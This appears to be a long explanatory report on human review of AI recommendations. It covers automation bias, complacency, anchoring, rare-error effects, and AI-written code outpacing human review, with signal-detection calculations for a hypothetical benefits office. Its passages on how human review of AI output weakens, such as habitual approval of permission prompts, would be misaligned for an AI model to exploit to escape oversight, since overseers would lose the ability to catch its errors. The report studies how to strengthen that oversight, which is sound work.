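The experiment doesn't refute the human-factors research, because the median participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes and learned the right answer after every statement, whereas a caseworker may supervise a tool for years and rarely hear which of her decisions were wrong. But the result does show that people who check less don't necessarily defer to the tool more, since they can look at the evidence briefly and still overrule the tool confidently. Both habits are reasons for an operator not to have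 people decide the cases on which the tool is most reliable, provided that the tool's confidence is justified.

Experts also struggle to combine a tool's judgement with their own. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Alex Moehring about an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, yet seeing its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. The assessments improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

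Part of the explanation is that the radiologists treated the AI's assessment as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray and much of it repeated what they had already seen. They also gave the AI too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers' main error was overconfidence in their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may judge their own abilities well but distrust outside advice. If that is right, an operator can't take *V*(*x*) from a study of amateurs and has to estimate it with its own staff. It may also need to hide uncertain scores, which were nearly useless to the fact-checkers and harmful to the radiologists.

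The best way to divide decisions changes as tools improve. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with 5,000 of the statements and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. They assumed that people would respond to a given score as they had in 2024.

| Who decides | Correct, GPT-4o | Correct, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 73.3% | 86.4% |
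| People, with the AI's score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| The best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision would have been slightly better than leaving everything to the AI. With the newer model, it would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points. If decisions were divided, people would still make roughly one in seven, but this would hardly affect overall accuracy. Nobody has yet tested these predictions with new participants. The newer model may also be more accurate than its score, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

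Fact-checking leaves out some reasons for involving people. For example, a claimant may have a right to explain her circumstances to a person. The method can account for aims other than accuracy, but only if the operator can measure them.

### More output than people can review

A division of work that suits today's volume may fail when the tool produces more. Software companies have met this problem early. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before they are merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

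By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the goal, attributing about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
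| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentages show, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

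A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. He et al. found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught what people missed. But these measures would miss faults that nobody had found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. A sudden fall in quality is therefore unlikely, but the lost review may still have done harm.

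The pattern is less clear across companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't account for all of the difference.

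Requiring approval from senior staff can make the bottleneck worse. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get more senior colleagues to approve AI-assisted changes (*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, The Straits Times). Senior engineers may spot more faults, but there are fewer of them to read a growing number of changes.

Coding tools that ask the user's permission before running a command create a similar burden. If nearly every request is harmless, the user is nearly always right to approve and soon has little reason to read the next one. The operator can't tell from a high approval rate whether this has happened. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of recommendations, and one who never read them would approve 100%. The operator can reduce the burden by blocking the most dangerous actions, allowing harmless ones without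 a request, and requiring approval only for the rest.

Some code reviewers now use AI to decide where to look. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to prioritise between changes and 13% to prioritise between pull requests. This saves time if the AI can recognise risky work, but if it overlooks a kind of fault, it may also direct reviewers away from code that contains it.

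### Where the benefits office should spend its hours

The benefits office faces the same risk if it uses the tool's confidence to decide which claims a caseworker sees. Suppose the tool reports a 97% chance of being right on each of the 10,000 claims and is right on 9,700 of them, so its scores are calibrated across the whole office. Suppose also that caseworkers are right 95% of the time when deciding alone and do no better when they see the tool's score. Under the rule of Agarwal and colleagues, the office would automate every claim and make 300 wrong decisions, all against irregular earners.

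If the designers had identified that group, they could have calibrated the scores separately for each group. The tool would then report 100% for steady earners and 80% for irregular ones, and the same rule would send the irregular earners to caseworkers. The table compares four ways of handling the month's claims. The figures for the six-minute check are based on the earlier assumption that caseworkers correct 30% of the tool's wrong recommendations and wrongly change 1% of the right ones.

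| Arrangement | Minutes per claim seen | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The tool decides every claim | none | 300 |
| Caseworkers check every recommendation | 6 | 307 |
| Caseworkers decide 1,500 claims chosen at random | 40 | 330 |
| Caseworkers decide the 1,500 irregular claims | 40 | 75 |

Giving caseworkers 40 minutes does little good if they review the wrong claims. If claims were selected at random, most would come from steady earners, for whom the tool makes no mistakes and caseworkers make some. Even if the extra time made caseworkers perfect, the tool would still make 255 wrong decisions on the claims they didn't review.

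An office that doesn't yet know where its tool fails should therefore spend some of its hours finding out. In 100 hours, caseworkers could investigate 150 randomly chosen claims for 40 minutes each, using full earnings records and without seeing the tool's answer. On average they would find four or five wrong decisions, all concerning irregular earners, who make up only 15% of claimants. Someone who read those files together would have a good chance of noticing what they had in common. Once the office had identified the group, the other 900 hours would still allow 36 minutes for each irregular earner's claim.

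To catch faults too rare to show up in such a sample, the office could let any claimant ask for a caseworker to decide the claim from scratch. Claimants often know that their circumstances are unusual before anyone at the office does, though those who most need a caseworker may be the least likely to ask.

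## Reviewing recommendations and accepting wrong ones

A caseworker in the benefits office opens a claim from a woman who worked for half the year and now has no income. The tool has averaged her wages and recommends paying her 175 a fortnight, but the law entitles her to 600. The caseworker approves the 175, even though her payslips are one click away.

The office's records show only the approval, not the reason for it. The caseworker may have been too tired late in a long shift to take in what was on the screen. She may have skipped the payslips because the tool is nearly always right, or read them and trusted the tool over them. Or she may have tried to work out her own figure but started from 175 and adjusted it too little. A break would help with tiredness but not with a misleading starting figure, so an office that wants fewer wrong approvals needs to know what is causing them.

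### Four routes to a wrong approval

The control problem that human-factors researchers describe includes fading attention, complacency and automation bias. Vigilance, or sustained attention to a source that rarely signals anything, fades mainly with time on the task. Complacency, or checking a reliable tool too little, depends more on the tool's record than on time. People with automation bias let the tool's output replace other evidence. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number seen, occurs whether that number came from a machine, a colleague or a misprint.

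In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. They proposed that both occur because people, consciously or not, trust the system more than it deserves and give it too little attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, such as when a caseworker has to answer the phone while approving claims.

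Automation bias can lead people to do the wrong thing or to do nothing. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. Pilots make the opposite kind of error when the autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude and they don't correct it because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

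There are two main explanations for why people accept wrong recommendations. One is that they use the output as a shortcut to save effort, without necessarily believing that the machine knows better. The other is that they believe it does. Jovchevski and colleagues accordingly distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and still follow the tool. They think the weak form closely resembles complacency.

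In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues instead distinguish the two by how the tool fails. They associate automation bias with wrong advice, and complacency with advice that should have appeared but did not. An office should use one of these definitions consistently, since the same approval can count as complacency under one and automation bias under another.

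The table shows what the benefits office might observe in each case.

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fading attention | Caseworkers catch fewer errors as the shift goes on, and more again after a break |
| Complacency | They open fewer payslips after a long run of correct recommendations, especially when busy, and more after a visible failure |
| Automation bias | They accept a wrong recommendation more often when they think it came from the tool than when they think it came from a colleague |
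| Anchoring | Their final amounts lean towards the first figure they saw, whoever supplied it, but not if they enter their own figure first |

The office can get the first two observations from its ordinary records if it knows which recommendations were wrong. For the other two, it needs to run an experiment, giving caseworkers old claims and randomly varying who supposedly made the recommendation and when the figure appears. Varying the supposed source detects only the part of the problem that is specific to machines, so it would miss a caseworker who accepts anything that arrives already filled in.

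Several causes can also contribute to the same approval. A complacent caseworker who only glances at the payslips is more likely to settle on a figure near the tool's.

### Watching the obstacle and doing nothing

An obvious remedy is to make people look at the evidence. Volvo Cars tested something close to this on a track near Gothenburg. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the reactions of the 76 who took part in two of them.

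Each driver sat at the wheel of a car that appeared to drive itself, with a safety driver in the back seat to make sure it did. The instructions explained the system's limits and gave examples of when the driver would have to intervene, such as when there were objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got reminders to watch the road. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

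The automated car followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without trouble. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have seen the object briefly from the top of a rise about eight seconds earlier. The automated car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, although all but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, as did 12 of the other 46.

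Drivers' expectations seem to explain the crashes better than their eyesight does. Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation. The 26 drivers with low trust started to steer about 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust group.

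However, the researchers asked about trust only after the event, and a driver who has just watched the car hit something may conclude that she must have trusted it, so the answers can't prove that trust came first. Attention was also relevant. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road comparatively little during the preceding half hour. Complacency during the quiet drive may have left them slower to understand what they saw, even when they were looking straight at it.

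Forcing caseworkers at a benefits office to open every payslip would be like requiring drivers to keep their eyes on the road. The payslips would be on the screen, but caseworkers would see no reason to act on them if they assumed that the tool had already accounted for the dates of employment.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

The Volvo drivers met one obstacle in half an hour, and people are worse at finding things that are rare, even when they are searching hard. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that started this line of research. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect also occurs in trained searchers, including radiologists and airport security officers.

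This differs from fading attention. In classic vigilance experiments, the signal appears briefly, so a watcher whose mind wanders for a moment can miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work the image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. A benefit claim also stays in view until the reviewer chooses to move on.

One leading account holds that searchers apply two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they look before giving up. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), research consistently finds that when targets are rare, the main effect is that people demand more evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell targets from other things changes little. They miss more targets but usually raise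 fewer false alarms.

Feedback appears to be an important part of the cause. When people are told after each image whether they were right, they learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blood cells, people shifted towards answering "nothing there" only when they received this feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more things as targets when real ones became rare.

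A caseworker seldom hears whether her approval was correct, which might keep her from learning to expect few errors. But if the office tells its staff that the tool is right 97% of the time, they will expect few errors anyway. None of these experiments involved benefit claims, and checking a payslip against a recommendation differs somewhat from searching an image, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

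If half the recommendations in a trial are wrong, reviewers will expect errors and will probably catch a larger share of them than if only 3% were wrong. The experiment on greenhouse gas figures by Beck and colleagues may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors when errors are rare.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Recent experiments have examined what happens when a language model gives a wrong recommendation, which it can do in fluent and confident prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and co-authors report a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically.

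Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the physicians' reasoning.

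| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the researchers introduced errors in only three. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the unadjusted difference of 14 points in correct diagnoses corresponds to about 29 points in the altered cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group did.

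Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a wider public. They propose adding a third system of thought, artificial reasoning outside the head, to fast intuition and slow deliberation. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

Wharton researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents is the answer that comes to mind. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted wrong answers from the AI 80% of the time, the figure that made the work famous.

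PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people with more trust in technology were more likely to follow faulty suggestions, while those who enjoy hard thinking or score well on unfamiliar problems rejected them more often. In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the assistant, and half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit generally lowered accuracy, and people still relied heavily on the assistant.

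Many people get these puzzles wrong without help, so the 80% does not measure how much harm the AI did. Someone who was already going to answer ten cents gives up very little judgment by agreeing with the AI. "Cognitive surrender" is also broader than any of the four causes above, since people might barely check an answer because they are complacent or because they believe the machine is better at puzzles.

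### Would any wrong advice have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the physicians' trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial's results can't settle this, because ChatGPT was the only source of wrong advice.

It also had no group that worked without advice. If physicians working alone would have scored about 73% on these cases, the faulty advice did no harm overall, and the whole difference between the groups came from the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 85% alone, the whole difference came from the harm done by faulty advice. To separate these possibilities, a trial would need at least four groups: correct advice from the AI, wrong advice from the AI, the same wrong advice from a colleague, and no advice.

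Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) address the main part of the objection with an experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed each of 1,339 working teachers in Greece one piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. They randomly assigned whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether the teacher was told it came from a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

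A list beside the work showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. The fair mark was 8 for work with four correct parts and 2 for work with one. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. If they had all left it at 5, the average distance from the fair mark would have been 3 in every group.

| Fair mark | Supposed source of the 5 | Average distance from fair mark | As a share of the 3-point error |
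|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is harsh) | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| 8 (the 5 is harsh) | Algorithm | 1.58 | 53% |
| 2 (the 5 is lenient) | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
| 2 (the 5 is lenient) | Algorithm | 1.81 | 60% |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an algorithm. The wrong mark and the work were the same under both labels, so the content of the advice can't explain the difference. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The researchers emphasise a figure of 22%, which comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. That regression puts the difference at 0.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.50.

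When the mark was too lenient, the label had no statistically significant effect. The estimate was −0.11, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect larger than the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not show that teachers treat lenient machines and lenient colleagues alike. A regression that combined both scenarios gives better evidence, and it found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

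So Zwaan and her co-authors are right about most of the problem, but not all of it. Teachers left nearly half of a harsh error in place when they thought a colleague had made it, and slightly more when they thought an algorithm had. Goulas and colleagues interpret these data as strong anchoring on the suggested mark. But the experiment had no group that graded without a suggested mark, so some of the remaining distance may have another cause, such as a reluctance to give any student 2 out of 10.

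The reason for the extra deference is less certain. The researchers suggest that harshness makes an algorithm look competent, and in their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper also reports that teachers generally thought algorithms less able than colleagues, even in the harsh scenario, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred because they thought the algorithm was more able. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust did not make the teachers more vigilant.

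The effect was larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. An office's most technically minded staff may therefore not be its best reviewers.

The checklist limits what the experiment can show about everyday grading, where teachers have no list of the correct parts and may be tired, with many scripts to mark. It also makes the result more troubling, because the teachers needed only a moment to work out the fair mark. If caseworkers in the benefits office behaved as the teachers did, they would defer to the tool most when its errors hurt claimants, through underpayments or false debts.

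The best remedy also depends on why people defer to the tool. If they give special weight to machines, changing the tool's presentation might help. If they anchor on any figure they see, the office would do better to have caseworkers record their own figure before looking at the tool's.

### How often a reviewer should overrule

Accepting an error is not always a failure of review. A tool that is right 97% of the time deserves some deference, and a reviewer who overruled it at every slight doubt would do more harm than good. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model decisions of this kind, shows how much deference makes sense.

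Suppose that each claim leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion, *x*. For right recommendations, *x* follows a bell curve centred on −*d*′/2. For wrong ones it follows a bell curve of the same shape centred on +*d*′/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so *d*′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well she can tell the two kinds apart. This is her sensitivity. She overrules the tool whenever *x* exceeds a threshold *c*, her criterion. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

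catch rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

wrongful reversal rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

A caseworker who catches 40% of wrong recommendations and reverses 2% of right ones has

*d*′ = *z*(0.40) − *z*(0.02) = −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.80

*c* = −[*z*(0.40) + *z*(0.02)]/2 = (0.25 + 2.05)/2 = 1.15

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. The caseworkers in earlier examples, who caught 30% and reversed 1%, also have a sensitivity of 1.80, but their criterion is 1.43. They are just as good at telling right from wrong recommendations and merely slower to act on a suspicion. An office that compared only catch rates would wrongly conclude that they were less able.

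The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let *k* be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the cost of reversing a right one. Given a suspicion *x*, the odds that the recommendation is wrong are *p*/(1 − *p*) × e^(*d*′*x*). Overruling is worthwhile when these odds multiplied by *k* are greater than one, so the best criterion is

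*c** = ln[(1 − *p*)/(*pk*)] / *d*′

With 3% of recommendations wrong and equal costs, this puts the criterion at ln(0.97/0.03)/1.80, or about 1.93. The caseworker then catches only 15% of wrong recommendations, Φ(0.90 − 1.93), and reverses about 0.2% of right ones. This criterion still minimizes the total number of wrong decisions. In a month of 10,000 claims, the office would make about 277 wrong decisions, against 374 if she lowered the criterion enough to catch 40% of wrong recommendations.

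The caseworker who catches 40% of errors shows why. She doubts 120 of the 300 wrong recommendations, but also 194 of the 9,700 right ones. The tool is therefore right in 62% of the cases where she doubts it enough to overrule it.

A low catch rate is therefore poor evidence of bias unless one also knows how often the tool errs and how often the reviewer wrongly overrides it. When targets become rare, searchers shift in the direction the formula recommends. The physicians may also have had good reason to trust ChatGPT. Its unaltered advice seems to have been good, since the group that received it got nine in ten diagnoses right. A doctor used to advice of that quality would not expect errors in half the cases. The teachers have less of an excuse, because the checklist gave them the answer and they did not need to judge how reliable the grader was.

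The argument that acceptance is rational applies to a reviewer who examines a claim and finds too little reason to overrule the recommendation. A reviewer who never opens the payslips has a sensitivity near zero, meaning they can barely tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and changing their threshold for overruling cannot fix that. Fading attention and complacency can both reduce sensitivity in this way.

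### When mistakes differ in cost

The two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful, as assumed so far. A claimant who wrongly loses 425 a fortnight may fall behind on her rent, while the office can often correct a wrongful reversal that pays someone too much. The table varies only the relative harm of the two errors, keeping the sensitivity at 1.80 and the error rate at 3%.

| Cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, relative to reversing a right one | Best criterion | Wrong recommendations caught | Right ones reversed |
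|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.16 | 40% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 60% | 6% |
| 32 | 0.01 | 81% | 18% |

The caseworker who catches 40% is thus overruling too often if the two mistakes are equally bad, about as often as she should if accepting an error is four times as bad, and not often enough if it is ten times as bad. Whether she trusts the tool too much depends on how bad each mistake is, and for whom. This was easy to judge for the Volvo drivers, because needless steering on an empty track does almost no harm compared with a collision. The rarity of obstacles therefore could not justify waiting to see what the car would do.

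People respond to what is at stake. Rewards weaken the effect of rarity, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. But a caseworker's own incentives may conflict with claimants' interests. If her manager questions her whenever she overrules a recommendation but never when she accepts one, she will gradually come to require more evidence of an error before overruling than is good for claimants.

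The office can also improve decisions by telling caseworkers where the tool's errors occur. All 300 errors a month fall on the 1,500 irregular earners, among whom the tool is wrong 20% of the time. A caseworker who knows only the average error rate of 3% will be as reluctant to reverse the tool on a suspicious claim from a student as on one from a salaried clerk. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as reversing a right one, the best criterion for irregular earners is ln(0.80/0.20)/1.80, or 0.77, at which a caseworker catches 55% of the errors and reverses about 5% of the right recommendations. For steady earners, she should accept the tool's answer. This reduces wrong decisions from 277 to about 191 a month, even if caseworkers get no better at judging claims.

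Raising sensitivity takes better evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did better on average when they received contextual information about the patient. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a full set of dated payslips. If this raised a caseworker's sensitivity from 1.80 to 3, and she judged every claim by the criterion that is best when both kinds of error are equally bad, she would catch 63% of wrong recommendations and reverse 0.4% of right ones. The monthly total of wrong decisions would fall from 277 to about 148.

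In the model, a caseworker can also only accept or overrule a recommendation, but in practice she could investigate the ones she doubts. The caseworker who catches 40% of errors doubts 314 claims a month. If she could pass them to a colleague who worked out each one from the full records in 40 minutes, they would take about 209 hours. At the 5% error rate assumed for caseworkers who decide alone, the colleague would get about 16 wrong. Adding the 180 errors she never suspected gives 196 wrong decisions, compared with 374 if she overruled every recommendation she doubted.

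## Warnings, training and other help for reviewers

A manager who wants caseworkers to catch more of the tool's mistakes can start with a line of text on the screen. More expensive options include a training course, a warning light, written explanations, or a rule that caseworkers decide before they see the recommendation. These measures can lower reviewers' criterion, so that they overrule more recommendations whether right or wrong, or raise their sensitivity, so that they better distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. A trial can separate these effects only if it scores reviewers on both right and wrong recommendations.

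### A line of warning

A warning is meant to counter complacency and automation bias by reminding people that the tool makes mistakes. Reading it once takes almost no time, but if caseworkers spent ten seconds on it at every claim, it would take up 28 of the office's 1,000 hours a month.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people. Participants imagined that they were doctors and classified invented tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether the samples had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 samples, they saw a recommendation from a supposed AI. Ten recommendations were wrong, all for samples with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

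Before starting, some participants in the first experiment read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. The warning in the other two experiments was a general statement that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third experiment added a group that read this warning but worked without the AI's help. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI misjudged. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

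| Experiment | Message | Errors in the first part | Errors later, with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Telling reviewers the risk of error seems to work better than telling them the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The group that read "20% wrong" clearly outperformed only the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. Since either wording takes the same space, an office may as well state the error rate, but the choice will probably make little difference.

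The same general warning, on the same task, cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third. Even with a warning, people who had the AI got 32% of these samples wrong, compared with 4% for people without it.

Vicente and Matute also conclude that the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistake when they later made decisions without its help. In the third experiment, the unwarned group's later error rate differed significantly from that of the group that never had the AI, while the warned group's did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant either, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

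The warnings did not make people reject good advice. When the AI was right, participants made errors about as often with a warning as without one. But the samples were easy, and participants could see for themselves when the AI was right. A caseworker who needs 40 minutes to work out someone's income can't see at a glance whether a recommendation is right, and a general warning might lead her to overturn more correct ones.

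None of the messages specified which samples the AI misjudged, even though these were easy to recognise. The benefits office could write a more useful warning once it had found the fault: "This tool spreads earnings over the whole year. Check the employment dates of anyone who did not work all year." Such a warning would show a caseworker which cases to check without changing her trust in the tool's other recommendations.

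### Training

A 20-hour AI-literacy course did not eliminate automation bias in the earlier trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken the course, yet those who were offered faulty ChatGPT advice still scored lower on average than those who were offered sound advice. Such courses should reduce automation bias by correcting an exaggerated idea of the tool's abilities, and this one may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

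If ten caseworkers share the office's 1,000 hours of monthly reviewing time, a 20-hour course for all of them takes 200 hours, or a fifth of one month's total. Training each new recruit takes another 20 hours.

Training might work better if people watched the tool fail. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI make mistakes from the beginning followed its advice less, at the risk of rejecting it too often. Beck and colleagues, however, found no clear difference between labellers whose first three suggestions were all wrong and those whose first three were all right. People may forget a few early failures, or learn nothing from them about where the tool will fail next. A course built around the tool's own past errors would at least teach them where it tends to fail.

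### A traffic light beside the recommendation

Training may take place months before a caseworker sees a wrong recommendation, but a behavioural nudge can reach her as she makes the decision. A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving people free to choose. In a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a nudge with 72 physicians trained in using language models. The minimum was ten hours of training, according to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

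Each physician diagnosed six written cases in a session of about 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. A control group, chosen at random, saw the recommendations alone. The other physicians also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, at the top of the panel
- a rating and a coloured light for the case in hand

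Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could therefore be trivial, or about as large as the 14 points by which faulty advice lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial.

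No group saw only one of the cues, so it is hard to tell which one produced the effect. The accuracy figure resembles the messages that Vicente and Matute tested. The light may have mattered more, because it adds evidence about the particular case, which should raise sensitivity.

A light of this kind can help only when the checking models detect the mistake. The researchers planted the errors, and planted errors may be easier for another model to detect than those language models normally make. GPT-5.1 was also rating recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. If the light's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, the two sensitivities combine as √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). If the caseworker and the light each had a sensitivity of 1.80, their combined sensitivity would be 2.55, and the office's wrong decisions would fall from 277 a month to about 200. But if the checking models also accept averaged incomes,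 the light will be green for claims the caseworker should doubt.

How often a red light is justified also depends on the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights are justified. In the benefits office, where 3% are wrong, the light would turn red for 240 wrong recommendations and 970 right ones out of every 10,000, so only one red light in five would be justified. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, and caseworkers could come to ignore the light.

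Nudges that work in a pilot can also fail in a larger trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* concerns six prompts in a health-records system, designed to help clinicians follow a guideline on treating older adults with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5.1 percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full trial found no effect. The prompts did not involve AI advice, but this result is still a reason to wait for a larger trial, in ordinary working conditions, before relying on the traffic light.

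### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help a reviewer check an answer or merely make the answer more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. In other studies, explanations increased over-reliance.

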